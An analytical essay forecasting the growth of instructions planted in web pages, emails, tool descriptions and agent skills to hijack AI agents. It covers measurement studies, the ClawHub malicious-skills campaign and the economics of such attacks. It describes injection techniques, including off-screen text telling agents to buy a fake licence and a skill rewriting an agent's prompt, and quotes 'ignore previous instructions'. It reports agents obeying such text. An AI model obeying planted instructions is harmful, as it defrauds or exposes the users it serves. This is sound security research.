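# Forecasting the growth of instructions planted for AI agents

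## What is being forecast, and why today's rate may not last

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that reads outside content and takes actions, such as browsing, sending email, running code or making payments. Examples include coding assistants and browser agents, and *CommandSans* (2025) adds email managers and document processors. A language model receives both its instructions and the content it reads as text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. An outsider who can write something the agent will read can therefore try to give it instructions. Text that an outsider places for this purpose is a planted instruction, and security researchers call the technique indirect prompt injection. The forecasting problem is to estimate how common planted instructions will become and how often agents will obey them.

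*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, a July 2026 post by researchers at the security company Zscaler, describes a fake documentation site for a Python library. The site was stuffed with search keywords so that an agent looking for help with the library would probably land there. The page looked like ordinary developer documentation to a person, but it also contained a passage placed thousands of pixels off the left edge of the screen, where software reading the page's code would still find it. The passage told the agent that buying a $3.00 developer licence would make a certain error go away. The site repeated this demand in the structured data that websites publish for search engines, and it supplied a card checkout link and a cryptocurrency wallet.

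Zscaler then built its own agent with browsing and payment tools, no spending limit and no real money, and ran it on 26 language models. The agent paid when running on four of them, but Zscaler did not report any payments by agents outside this test. The wallet has received payments, but for larger amounts than those listed on the page, and the researchers think these may come from earlier attacks by the same person. Human visitors to the page can pay in the same ways, so even a $3 payment would not prove that an agent had made it.

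Hiding text from people but not from agents takes little skill. *Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes hiding six instructions in a fake council page about bin collections. The tools that turn a web page into plain text for a model ignore styling, including styling that makes words white or invisible, so four of the instructions reached the model looking like any other sentence on the page. The tools skipped the other two, which were in an HTML comment and an image description. One person tested one page, so the test illustrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how often agents encounter such text.

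A planted instruction is malicious if it is meant to steal, destroy or defraud, and many are not. *AI threats in the wild* (Brunner, Liu and Pande, Google, 2026) searched a public archive of web pages and found pranks, attempts to promote a business and attempts to keep AI systems off a site, along with a small number of instructions aimed at stealing data or deleting files. Counts that combine malicious instructions with the rest can alarm people needlessly. ilsoftware.it's *Un sito può dare ordini nascosti agli agenti AI* reported a scan by the firm Signals Corps in which nearly 8,000 sites sent technical headers addressed to AI systems. Only some of those headers were meant to manipulate the systems reading them, including one that told them to answer "meow".

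The forecast matters most to people who write or review safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides it into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, which is the set of conditions under which the argument holds. Suppose a company wants to let an agent like Zscaler's buy software. Its safety case could be right when written but wrong a year later if it argues that the risk is acceptable because scans of the web find hardly any malicious planted instructions, so the agent will hardly ever read one.

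### From planting to harm

A planted instruction does nothing until an agent reads it and obeys. A forecaster can write the steps as a product:

*expected harmful hijacks = tasks × items read per task × share of items read that carry a malicious planted instruction × attack success rate*

An item is a single page, email, review or file. The attack success rate is the share of encounters in which the agent does what the planted instruction asks.

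In an example with invented numbers, a company's agents carry out 1 million tasks a month and read 20 items per task, or 20 million items in total. One item in a million carries a malicious planted instruction, so the agents encounter 20 such instructions a month. If they obey 2% of them, the expected number of harmful hijacks is 0.4 a month, or one every two and a half months.

That figure is an average. If hijacks were independent, the chance of at least one in a given month would be 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33%. They probably would not be, because agents that share a model and land on the same page will tend to fail together. The company might go a long time without a hijack and then have several in one afternoon.

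The last term, the success rate, also has to reflect which agents encounter the bad pages. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 80% of encounters involve a cheap model that follows the planted instructions 8% of the time, and 20% involve a strong model that follows them 0.5% of the time. The true success rate is 6.5%, while a plain average of the two models gives 4.25%. The product also counts every hijack equally, whether it loses $3 or wipes a disk.

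### Four quantities that come apart

The number planted is how many planted instructions exist. Prevalence is the share of pages, hosts, messages or listings that carry one on a given date. The encounter rate is how often an agent in use reads one, per task or per item read. It depends on both prevalence and what agents read. Successful attacks are the cases where a planted instruction hijacks the agent that reads it. A rise in one of these measures is easy to mistake for a rise in all of them.

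The measured prevalence of planted instructions depends on the unit counted. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts instructions, pages and hosts separately. It reports one stock wording on 548 pages, all on a single host, and another on 1,019 pages spread over 1,018 hosts. The second wording is about twice as common as the first when counted by page, but about a thousand times as common when counted by host.

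The invented company can show how far the rest may diverge. Its second year looks like this:

| Invented figures | This year | Next year |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious pages planted | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Pages on the web | 1 billion | 4 billion |
| Prevalence, per million pages | 1 | 0.5 |
| Agent tasks a month | 1 million | 10 million |
| Items read per task | 20 | 50 |
| Malicious share of items read, per million | 1 | 3 |
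| Encounters a month | 20 | 1,500 |
| Attack success rate | 2% | 1% |
| Harmful hijacks a month | 0.4 | 15 |

The prevalence of planted instructions halves because the web grows faster than the number of planted instructions. The malicious share of what agents read still triples, because attackers learn to push their pages up the search results, as the builder of the fake documentation site tried to do. The models also get better at resisting. Hijacks rise more than thirtyfold, but someone who watched only web scans, or only tests of the models, would conclude that the risk had halved.

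Hijacks can also become rarer while attackers plant more pages. Attackers might plant ten times as many pages as this year while search engines bury nearly all of them, so that only one in 10 million items that agents read is malicious. With this year's tasks and success rate, the company's agents would then meet two malicious instructions a month, and the expected number of hijacks would fall to 0.04.

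Experiments give some support for treating the number of planted instructions and their success rate separately. In *Voluntary Servitude* (2026), researchers put an attacker's reviews on a jeep-tour page with 120 reviews in total. Across the two models tested, the attack succeeded 74% of the time with four planted reviews and 78% with 32, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On one model, it worked almost every time regardless of the number. On the other, the success rate rose from 52% to 64%, with dips in between, so quantity may still have a modest effect. But with rates this close overall, an attacker has little reason to plant 32 reviews instead of four.

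Many published success rates also come from tests in which the agent is certain to encounter a planted instruction. The public competition in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), for example, used 41 scenarios, each with a slot for the attacker's text. Results from such tests can be used to estimate only the last term of the product.

### Why an attacker is unlike a worn part

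Safety cases were developed for machinery. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace their formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and note that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate domains. There is a good statistical reason to be careful when applying methods from one to the other.

A relief valve might stick once in 10,000 openings because of metal and dirt. If an engineer fits a second valve behind it, the first does not start sticking more often in response. Wear raises the failure rate with age, but testing can show how quickly. For valves of a given age and make, the rate is close to stationary, meaning that its underlying value stays the same, so past counts can be used to estimate future ones. After *n* independent trials with no failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*,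 so three million openings without a stuck valve would put the rate below about one in a million.

A rate is non-stationary when its underlying value changes over time, so past counts do not directly estimate future ones. Attackers produce rates like this because they can look at a design and respond to it. The $3 price may be an example. Amit Banker, a director of research at Zscaler, told SC Media that he suspects the scammers chose amounts between $1 and $5 to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' typical spending limits. If he is right, the scammers set their price to fit the limits, which therefore did not stop the theft.

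Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* describes a similar case in email, a campaign that the security firm Barracuda analysed in October 2026. The message contained an ordinary phishing lure for the recipient and hidden text for the AI assistant that summarises the inbox. If the recipient overlooked the email, the assistant might still present it as urgent. The message came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that check the sender's reputation. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

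Against opponents like these, the 3/*n* rule at best describes the past. If an agent reads 3 million items without a hijack, the company has learned something about that agent, those items and the attackers active at the time. Next year there may be more attackers, or they may have read about the agent's defences. The rate could also fall, because people give up on unprofitable schemes and models may get harder to fool.

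Safety-case practice allows for claims that expire. Buhl and colleagues include time limits among the assumptions that a safety case should state. Their worked sketch allows for one year of expected improvement in the AI system's abilities, after which the developer must prepare a new case. Feakins and colleagues want the safety case kept up to date from the start of development until decommissioning. However, the time limit in the sketch is based on the system's own abilities, and attackers may advance faster or slower than the system does.

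### Three explanations of a low rate

Measured rates of malicious planting are low in late 2026. Whether they stay low depends on the reason. The attack may be difficult or unprofitable, or attackers may not have started using it yet.

Planted instructions may be rare because agents are hard to hijack. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 planted instructions they had found on real pages and tested them on 13 models asked to summarise the pages. The models complied between 0.2% and 3.9% of the time depending on the format of the page, and small models reading plain text reached 8%. If difficulty is the reason, planting should stay rare even as agents multiply, until somebody finds wording that works and others copy it.

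But better wording seems to exist already. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) reports that coding agents with physical tasks obeyed instructions placed in emails, vendor updates and device-driver output 82% to 91% of the time. The two tests differ in the task as well as the text, so we cannot attribute the whole gap to better wording. Still, the higher figures make it hard to believe that agents in general are robust. Khodayari and colleagues suspect that their low figures are partly due to the static text they found, and expect that more adaptive attacks may follow. Although the difficulty of the attack plausibly explains why crude text fails, it seems a weak reason to expect that planting will stay rare.

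Perhaps, then, the attack works but attackers make more money in other ways. In *Notes from Underground*, a July 2026 post about criminal forums, analysts at the security company Proofpoint speculate that attackers have not switched to AI systems because targeting people is still so effective. If so, the rate will stay low while few agents hold anything worth stealing, even if they are easy to trick. It could stay low for good if companies keep money and passwords out of agents' reach, which is probably the strongest argument for expecting little growth. It could also climb quickly once enough agents have access to money or passwords. Google's researchers reason similarly when they predict growth, arguing that more capable AI systems are more valuable targets and that automation lowers the cost of attacking them. The permissions that companies give their agents would then be a much better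 guide to future growth than the trend in past counts.

The remaining possible explanation is that planting would already work and make money, but criminals have not yet taken it up. Proofpoint found tools on sale, from about $150 a month, that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. The listings don't show that anyone has bought the tools, and Proofpoint calls the techniques experimental. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* describes a more concrete case, in which researchers at Forever Security found a file in a customer's downloads folder that contained instructions for coding agents to install malware and send out session tokens. The researchers stopped it before it did meaningful damage. Security companies have an interest in raising alarm, so their predictions of a surge deserve some discount,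 though the file found on the customer's machine deserves less. If criminals are just late to adopt planting, it will grow even if nothing about agents changes, and a low count this year is of very little use for predicting next year's.

These explanations overlap. If a successful attack earns $3 and 1% of encounters succeed, the attacker earns three cents per encounter, so a model that resists better also makes attacks less profitable. But the explanations predict different things. If difficulty is holding planting back, skilled attackers should fail in tests too, and so far many of them succeed. If the reason is lack of profit, malicious instructions should appear first wherever agents can spend money or hold credentials. If the reason is late arrival, they should increase across email, web pages and software listings at roughly the same time, as the tools spread. The scattered cases from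 2026 fit either of the last two explanations, and there are too few to choose between them.

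## Establishing the starting rate and the recent trend

For web pages, the best starting rate comes from Khodayari and colleagues, because they published both a count and the number of pages they searched. They searched about half of the October 2025 release of Common Crawl, a public archive that copies billions of web pages for each release. That half contained 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts. A host is a single named site, such as shop.example.com, and can hold any number of pages.

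The team searched for 3,963 phrases. They collected wordings such as "ignore previous instructions" from earlier research and security reports, and generated variants by swapping in other verbs and nouns. They found 27,860 matches, many of them in tutorials, code samples and articles about prompt injection. Two reviewers kept the matches that worked as instructions to an AI system, judging matches together where the surrounding text was the same. This left 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts.

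That is about 8 pages per million. An agent reading pages at random would find a planted instruction on about one in 124,000, but real agents don't read at random. The team found that planted instructions were less common on the 10,000 most popular domains and concentrated on sites ranked between 100,000th and 1 millionth. Rates were higher for job listings, web hosting and shopping, even on some popular sites. An agent would probably meet fewer planted instructions than average if it mostly reads well-known news sites, and more if it looks for bargains or job openings.

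### How little of it is malicious

To study what the instructions were for, the team added pages from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for servers connected to the internet. This brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. The team found the extra pages by searching for the phrases, so these pages have no denominator and cannot be used to calculate a rate. An instruction could receive more than one label, so the rows below overlap.

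| Purpose | Instructions | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems | 8,894 | 7,311 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal data or content | 4,093 | 3,358 | 1,795 |
| Detecting AI visitors | 3,096 | 2,356 | 245 |
| Overriding other instructions, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 1,460 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 | 1,257 | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 | 10 |

Most of the disruptive instructions are commands to produce random numbers or repeat nonsense. They are a nuisance to a company scraping the site, but they don't steal or destroy anything. A small group of 157 instructions, on 141 pages, is worse because it includes commands such as deleting every file on a machine or dropping a database table. Of the 13 instructions aimed at stealing data, nine are requests for the model's system prompt (the developer's instructions to it) and four are requests for secrets.

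Destructive commands and attempted thefts together account for at most 151 malicious pages. Even if all of them came from Common Crawl, the rate would be about 0.13 per million pages, or one in 8 million. The rate for theft alone would be ten pages in 1.2 billion.

This figure could be too low. There is no separate category for fraud, so a scam like the fake developer licence that Zscaler found might be counted as promotion. The phrase list also misses unfamiliar wordings, other languages and text inside images, and the team describes the whole count as a lower bound. Still, 8 per million is roughly sixty times too high as a starting rate for forecasting instructions aimed at theft or destruction.

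### Pages, hosts and what counts as growth

Site operators placed about 81% of the instructions found in Common Crawl. These covered 7,491 pages but only 179 hosts, or about 42 pages per host. More than half of the operators' instructions were in HTTP headers, the technical notes a server sends with a page. An operator can add the same header to every page on a site by changing one server setting.

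Among other people's contributions, comments and forum posts accounted for 127 pages on 81 hosts, so a site rarely had more than one or two. Job ads, marketplace listings and similar material accounted for 2,058 pages on only 25 hosts, but each page might come from a different person.

The same change can therefore have a large effect on one count and little effect on another. In the combined data, 1,463 pages on two hosts contained a request for the AI to tell a story about some topic. If the two operators deleted that wording, the number of affected pages would fall by 12% and the number of affected hosts by 0.1%. Removing the wording mentioned earlier, which was found on 1,018 hosts, would halve the host count but reduce the page count by only 9%.

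Khodayari and colleagues recommend counting hosts when the operator placed the instruction and pages when many independent contributors share a platform. That seems right, but neither count measures how many people are planting instructions. The team grouped the instructions into 363 wordings, 54 of which accounted for 95% of the total. Some of those wordings may each come from a single person or tool. If so, the trend in either count depends on a fairly small number of decisions.

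### Google's 32% increase

The main evidence for a trend in malicious instructions comes from Google, whose researchers also used Common Crawl. They searched for well-known phrases, used Google's Gemini model to check whether each suspicious passage fitted the page around it, and then reviewed the results by hand. They repeated this on several monthly snapshots and found 32% more malicious detections in February 2026 than in November 2025. They did not publish the counts behind that percentage.

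If growth continued at the same pace, the arithmetic would be:

*growth per year = 1.32^(12/3) ≈ 3.0 times*

*doubling time = 3 × ln 2 / ln 1.32 ≈ 7.5 months*

A threefold yearly increase would matter a great deal to anyone writing a safety case. But two endpoints cannot establish it, partly because the counts may be small enough for chance to explain much of the difference. If two independent counts are *a* and *b*, the 95% range for their ratio is roughly (*b*/*a*) × e^(±1.96√(1/*a* + 1/*b*)). Raising both ends of that range to the fourth power turns a three-month change into a yearly one. With invented counts that all show a rise of about 32%, the results are:

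| Detections in November | Detections in February | Growth per year, 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 33 | 0.4 to 24 times |
| 100 | 132 | 1.1 to 8.6 times |
| 1,000 | 1,320 | 2.2 to 4.2 times |

A 32% rise over those three months would be decent evidence of rapid growth if it were based on 1,000 detections, but with only 25 it would be compatible with either a large fall or a large rise in planted instructions.

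Khodayari and colleagues' data give a rough idea of which row is realistic. Their search of half a crawl plus the extra sources found at most 151 malicious pages, so the same search of a full crawl might find up to about 300. But the pages they found were on at most 34 hosts. If pages on the same host usually reflect one person's decision, the effective number of independent events is in the tens, and the top row is more realistic. This is only a guide, because Google used different phrases and may have defined "malicious" differently.

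Even if the counts were large, comparing two dates would not show how the growth was spread over time. A 32% rise could come from steady growth, or from a single operator adding a bad instruction to a big site in January, with no other change. Google scanned snapshots between the two dates, so its researchers may know which is closer to what happened, but the published figure is a single percentage.

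The snapshots may also differ in size, since Google gives only a range of 2 to 3 billion pages each. At the same prevalence, a snapshot of 3 billion pages would contain 50% more malicious pages than one of 2 billion. Google calls the 32% a "relative increase" but doesn't say whether it adjusted for the number of pages scanned.

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares Google's findings with those of the security company Forcepoint. Neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint's researchers found the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tooling. If they are right, malicious planting could grow in steps as each new tool spreads, which a smooth annual percentage would describe badly. The 32% is a reason to lean towards growth, but a forecaster should put a very wide range around it.

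### Checking growth against old copies of the pages

Khodayari and colleagues also searched the Internet Archive, which keeps dated snapshots of web pages, for older copies of the Common Crawl pages that carried planted instructions in October 2025. Copies from a year earlier existed for 89% of the pages, and 65.8% of those copies already contained a planted instruction.

This puts a ceiling on how fast the whole stock grew. Suppose there are 100 affected pages in October 2025 and 66 of them were already affected in October 2024. The 2024 stock was then at least 66, so it grew by a factor of at most 100/66, or about 1.5. That calculation assumes that pages without an archived copy were similar to the rest. In the worst case, every one of them was new, and the ceiling rises to about 1.7. The same calculation works for the other two dates that the team checked:

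| Compared with October 2025 | Archived copies already affected | Most the stock can have grown | Same, if every unarchived page was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months earlier | 93.1% | 1.07 times | 1.13 times |
| 6 months earlier | 77.3% | 1.29 times | 1.41 times |
| 12 months earlier | 65.8% | 1.52 times | 1.71 times |

These are upper bounds because the researchers started with pages that still carried an instruction in October 2025, so the sample excludes any page that had one in 2024 but lost it before then. If there were 20 such pages in addition to the 66, the 2024 stock was 86 and grew by a factor of only 1.16. If there were 34, the stock did not grow. Sites that moved their pages to new addresses also inflate the estimate, since an old instruction at a new address looks like a new one.

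The additions were also uneven. The affected share rose by about 16 percentage points between April and July 2025 but by only 7 between July and October. A few large sites could easily cause a jump like the first. This unevenness is another reason not to annualize three months of change by raising it to the fourth power.

The team found direct evidence that removals are common when it rechecked 4,608 instructions in January 2026. These had been in the visible or hidden text of web pages, rather than in headers, comments or metadata. About 34% were gone, often because a listing had expired or somebody had changed a form. A few sites may have shown automated browsers a different page, but the team also reloaded pages in an ordinary browser and checked them by hand.

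Comparing removals with additions suggests that the whole stock may have stopped growing by late 2025. The instructions that disappeared from page text made up 10% of all instructions in the combined data, so the stock lost at least that much in about three months, even if no headers or comments were removed. Between July and October, new arrivals amounted to between 7% and 11% of the affected pages. The comparison is loose because the figures come from consecutive periods and different samples, but it does not support the idea that planting of every kind was multiplying.

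Turnover also means that a snapshot understates how many different instructions agents could encounter over a year. Suppose a group of pages always contains 100 planted instructions, and 34 of them are replaced with new ones every three months. After a year, the pages will have contained 236 distinct instructions, although every scan finds 100. An agent's daily risk depends on the 100 instructions present at a time, but the total of 236 matters to someone maintaining a blocklist of known bad pages.

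None of this contradicts Google's figure. Malicious pages made up at most 1.3% of the affected pages in Khodayari and colleagues' combined data. If the number of malicious pages had tripled over the year, it would have risen from 0.4 to 1.3 per 100 of today's affected pages, adding less than one percentage point to overall growth. The archive check could not detect such a change. It also covers October 2024 to October 2025, and Google's comparison began in November 2025. The archive evidence is therefore a poor argument against growth in malicious pages, though it is a good reason not to assume that pranks, promotion and copyright notices grew at the same rate.

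### What can bend a trend

Many measurement errors cancel out when a forecaster calculates growth, so the errors that matter are those that change over time. If a phrase list catches 20% of planted instructions in both years, each count is a fifth of the true number, but the ratio between the counts is right.

A fixed phrase list will probably find a smaller share of malicious pages over time, as attackers learn to reword their text. Suppose the true number of malicious pages doubles from 1,000 to 2,000, while the share the list can find falls from 40% to 20%. Scans before and after the change would each find 400 pages, so the doubling would look like no growth. This concern is realistic because Khodayari and colleagues cite work by Unit 42, the threat-research group at Palo Alto Networks, that documented disguised instructions and instructions that pages assemble dynamically. Simple phrase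 searches are bad at catching either.

The bias can also make growth look faster than it is. When prompt injection is in the news, more people write about it and more pranksters paste the famous phrases into their own sites. Google found that most matches from a naive search were harmless material such as research papers and security articles. Khodayari and colleagues discarded more than half of their Common Crawl matches for similar reasons. If reviewers mistakenly counted a small, constant share of such pages as attacks, a surge in articles about prompt injection would raise the attack count.

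Changes in the crawl can be just as misleading. Common Crawl skips sites that ask crawlers to stay away. More site owners may start asking because they object to AI companies collecting their text, and these owners also tend to plant instructions against AI scrapers. Their instructions would then disappear from the archive but remain on the web. Scammers want visitors and have little reason to block crawlers, so the malicious share of the planted instructions still in the archive would rise even without new attacks. A crawl that reached further into obscure sites would also find more planted instructions, because they are more common there.

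Some sites may show planted instructions only to agents. A site can often tell what kind of software is visiting and change the page it sends, a practice known as cloaking. Common Crawl would then record the harmless version. A few cloaked pages would only lower the measured starting rate, but if cloaking spread, the measured trend could fall while attacks increased. Better phrase lists would not find instructions that are missing from the crawl. Researchers would have to visit pages the way agents do, or companies would have to record what their agents read. Company records would also measure the encounter rate directly.

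### Email, résumés and tool servers

Outside the open web, reports of individual planted instructions are much more common than measurements of their frequency. Infosecurity Magazine reported that, besides the phishing campaign described earlier, Barracuda found an invoice email containing a hidden instruction for the AI that summarises messages. The instruction was to add a fake priority task changing a supplier's payment details, so that an employee might send money to the attacker. These cases show that attackers plant instructions in emails, but not how often they do so.

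Crawls of public web pages also miss most résumés, because applicants send them privately to employers. Barracuda describes a résumé with a hidden instruction for a screening tool to rate the applicant 10 out of 10. Khodayari and colleagues found 48 instructions promoting job candidates, on 40 web pages and 23 hosts, but these might be a tiny fraction of the total or a fair share of it.

The security vendor Ox Security provides percentages for software that agents install or connect to, but they are easy to misread. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the company examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026, including software packages, agent skills and MCP servers. An agent skill is a package of written instructions, often with code, that teaches an agent to do a task. An MCP server is a program that gives an agent access to tools such as a database or a calendar,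 and the agent reads the server's descriptions of those tools.

Ox found prompt injection or tool poisoning (planting instructions in a tool's description) in 22% of flagged MCP servers. The equivalent figure for agent skills was 26%, again apparently among flagged ones. Because flagged components already looked suspicious, these percentages don't measure how common planted instructions are overall. The 22% would be 0.22% of all servers if Ox had flagged 1% of them, and 2.2% if it had flagged 10%. The percentages describe how attackers work once they have chosen this channel, so a later rise to 30% could simply mean that attackers had stopped using other methods.

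| Channel | Period | What researchers counted | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages, all purposes | October 2025 | 9,676 pages (Khodayari and colleagues) | 1.2 billion addresses |
| Web pages, malicious | November 2025 to February 2026 | 32% increase (Google) | Not published |
| Job-candidate promotion on web pages | October 2025 | 48 instructions (Khodayari and colleagues) | None for résumés |
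| Phishing email | October 2026 | One campaign and some examples (Barracuda) | None |
| MCP servers | July to October 2026 | 22% with planted instructions (Ox Security) | Flagged servers only |
| Agent skills | July to October 2026 | 26% with planted instructions (Ox Security) | Flagged skills only |

Only web pages have a usable prevalence figure, and none of these channels has comparable counts from several dates. Comparing rows would make little sense, because an agent can ignore a web page without losing anything, whereas installing a skill means accepting its instructions.

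### The OpenClaw marketplace

One marketplace for agent skills, ClawHub, does have several dated counts from 2026. It is a public registry where people download skills for OpenClaw, an AI agent that became hugely popular early that year. These agents often have access to a person's email, files and passwords, so a malicious skill can be very valuable to its author.

Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) describes an audit of all 2,857 skills on ClawHub around the start of February. The security company found 341 malicious ones, or 11.9%. Of these, 335 appeared to belong to a single campaign. A typical listing looked professional and offered something like a cryptocurrency wallet tracker, but its prerequisites included installing another program, which stole passwords and wallets. By 16 February, ClawHub had grown to over 10,700 skills and Koi had found 824 malicious ones.

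The number of malicious skills had more than doubled in about two weeks, while their share had fallen to about 7.7%. Neither figure measures how often users encountered malicious skills. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that the attackers copied the names of popular skills and inflated their own ratings and download counts so that their listings would appear above legitimate ones. Users therefore probably encountered malicious skills more often than the share suggests.

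*From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) examined a copy of ClawHub from 20 April and confirmed 627 malicious skills out of 66,157. On 15 July, only 23 of the 627 were still identifiable in the registry, and all the malicious skills from the two most active publishers were gone.

| Date in 2026 | Malicious skills | Skills on ClawHub | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 February (Koi) | 341 | 2,857 | 11.9% |
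| 16 February (Koi) | 824 | Over 10,700 | About 7.7% |
| 20 April (*From Instructions to Exploits*) | 627 | 66,157 | 0.95% |

The share fell by a factor of about 12 between the first row and the last, mostly because the marketplace grew 23-fold. The change of method may also explain part of the drop, since the April team ran suspicious skills and reviewed the evidence by hand before confirming them as malicious. The July check followed up old skills and did not count new malicious ones that had arrived by then.

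Other counts show how much the method matters. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* says that a second security team had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts by 5 February, compared with the 824 that Koi reported eleven days later. *Technical Report* (2026) describes a scan of a historical copy of the same marketplace that confirmed only 76 malicious skills after removing duplicates. If a forecaster plotted all these numbers as one series, differences in method would make it rise and fall even if attackers' activity had not changed.

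Automatic scanners won't give a reliable rate either. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) compared three of them on 61,990 ClawHub skills and found that they disagreed on 23,702 (38%). A marketplace could therefore report a large change in malicious listings just by switching scanners.

The attackers were few, and one of the twelve accounts had published 677 of the 1,184 skills. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) found a similar concentration in a separate snapshot of 98,380 skills. It confirmed 157 as malicious, and a single actor was behind 54% of the activity. The platforms removed all 157 after the researchers reported them. Because publishing on ClawHub required only one text file and an account more than a week old, one person could add hundreds of skills in a few days, though a single moderator could also remove them all.

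Annualising such a burst gives a meaningless figure. Koi's count rose 2.4 times in 15 days, and at that rate it would grow about two billion times in a year. The useful measurements are how soon attackers arrived after the channel became valuable and how long their listings stayed up. On ClawHub, attackers arrived within weeks, and nearly all of the malicious skills found in April had gone by mid-July. An annual average would hide the weeks in between, when the risk to users was highest.

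ClawHub is also an imperfect example of planted instructions. *MalSkillBench* (2026) classifies 703 malicious skills from the marketplace and finds that 86% contained instructions for the user or the agent to install a fake prerequisite. The installed program was usually conventional malware, and a person could follow the instructions as easily as an agent. A few skills depended much more directly on the agent. One pair rewrote the agent's prompt so that the agent treated spreading the skill and collecting prompts as part of its job.

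This matters more for the forecast than the exact count. The ClawHub attackers acted before most criminals were familiar with AI agents, which weakens the idea that rates elsewhere are low only because of late adoption. They went after passwords, keys and cryptocurrency, as one would expect if profit decides where malicious instructions appear. But they mostly used tricks that already worked on people, so a boom in agents can bring a boom in attacks on their users without a comparable rise in planted instructions.

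## Working out when planting instructions pays

A criminal who wants money has a reason to plant instructions for agents only if the following condition holds:

*encounters × attack success rate × income per success > cost of planting + cost of being found by agents + cost of cashing out*

Encounters here are the times agents read this attacker's own text. Being found means getting a page high enough in the search results, or an email past enough filters, for an agent to read it. Cashing out means turning whatever the agent hands over into money the attacker can keep. The attacker breaks even when the two sides are equal.

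Herley (2014), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, gives a general version of this condition for online crime, in which the expected gain must exceed the cost. He averages the gain over all attempts, including failures, so one successful demonstration is weak evidence that an attack is profitable. He also argues that the cost is never quite zero and is the main limit on attackers. Spam, he points out, would overwhelm all other traffic if it were free to send.

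If twice as many agents search the web, a planted page should get roughly twice as many visits, and the extra visits cost the attacker almost nothing. Herley calls attacks like this scalable, meaning that doubling the number of targets far less than doubles the cost. But growth also attracts competitors. If the number of agents doubles while the number of rival fake pages triples, each page gets a third fewer visits.

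An agent's permissions mostly affect the attacker's income per success. An attacker can gain little from an agent that only summarises pages, but can take up to the spending limit from one with a payment card. Requiring a person to approve each payment lowers the success rate instead, because some approvers will notice that something is wrong.

Defences can change almost any term in the calculation. If developers train a model to resist planted instructions and attacks succeed half as often, attackers need twice as many encounters for the same number of successes. Search engines can make fake pages harder to find, and payment companies can close the accounts that collect the money.

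Automation makes planting instructions cheaper. A language model can write a plausible documentation site in minutes. Zscaler found that the person behind the fake Python page had ten GitHub repositories linking to similar sites, on subjects from restaurant bookings to visa applications. Automation could also change the economics of attacks tailored to one victim. Herley classed these attacks as non-scalable because somebody had to research each target, but language models can now do much of that research.

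### The $3 licence

Whoever built the fake documentation page tried to get agents to pay $3. The criminal tools that Proofpoint found on sale start at about $150 a month. There is no sign that the builder rented one, but an attacker who did, and who collected $3 at a time, would need 50 payments a month to cover the subscription. The number of encounters needed each month is therefore 50 divided by the success rate. The table repeats the calculation for a much smaller and a much larger income.

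| Attack success rate | Encounters a month at $0.18 per success | At $3 | At $300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.4% (4 in 26) | 5,400 | 325 | 3 or 4 |
| 1% | 83,000 | 5,000 | 50 |
| 0.1% | 830,000 | 50,000 | 500 |
| 0.01% | 8.3 million | 500,000 | 5,000 |

The 18-cent column is for an attacker who gets agents to install malware and then sells access to the infected machines. Herley cites a market that paid about $100 to $180 per thousand machines in developed countries, or 10 to 18 cents each, so control of an entire computer sold for less than one fake licence. Those prices are from the early 2010s, and a developer's laptop full of passwords may be worth far more. The $300 is an invented figure for an agent with a generous spending limit.

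Higher spending limits can outweigh improvements in the models. If companies raise their limits from $3 to $300 while the success rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, the break-even point drops from 5,000 encounters a month to 500, even though the models have become ten times harder to fool.

The only cost in the table is the subscription. If fees and disputed card payments take a fifth of the income, the attacker needs 6,250 encounters to cover the subscription, rather than 5,000. The attacker also has to pay for domain names and spend time on the sites.

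How hard it is to get 5,000 visits a month depends on the subject of the pages. Spread over ten sites, that is about 17 visits per site per day, which would be easy for a page near the top of a popular search. But the Python library is fake, so few agents have reason to look for it by name. The page's search keywords may attract agents with other installation problems, but genuine documentation will also appear in those searches. Zscaler doesn't report how many agents visited. The lack of $3 payments to the wallet is weak evidence that the scheme was earning little from agents, although card payments would not show up there.

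Cashing out should be a separate part of the condition because it has limited other crimes. Herley describes how thieves could steal bank passwords fairly easily but struggled to take the money, since banks reverse fraudulent transfers. They needed "money mules", people who accept a transfer and send it on in a form the bank can't reverse. A mule was useful only once or twice, so the supply of mules limited the business more than the supply of passwords did.

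An agent with a cryptocurrency wallet would remove that bottleneck, because it can make an irreversible payment directly to the thief. Zscaler's page included code for a transfer of about 0.0012 ether. An agent with cryptocurrency is therefore probably more useful to attackers than an agent with a card and the same spending limit.

### A share of models is not a share of encounters

The top row of the table uses Zscaler's result of 15.4% as the success rate, which is almost certainly wrong. That figure would be the share of encounters that end in payment only if visiting agents used all 26 models equally and each model either always paid or never paid.

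The four models were Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. If hardly any agents with payment tools run on them, the real success rate could be close to zero. If one of them powers a popular coding agent that can spend money, the rate for this page could be well above 15%.

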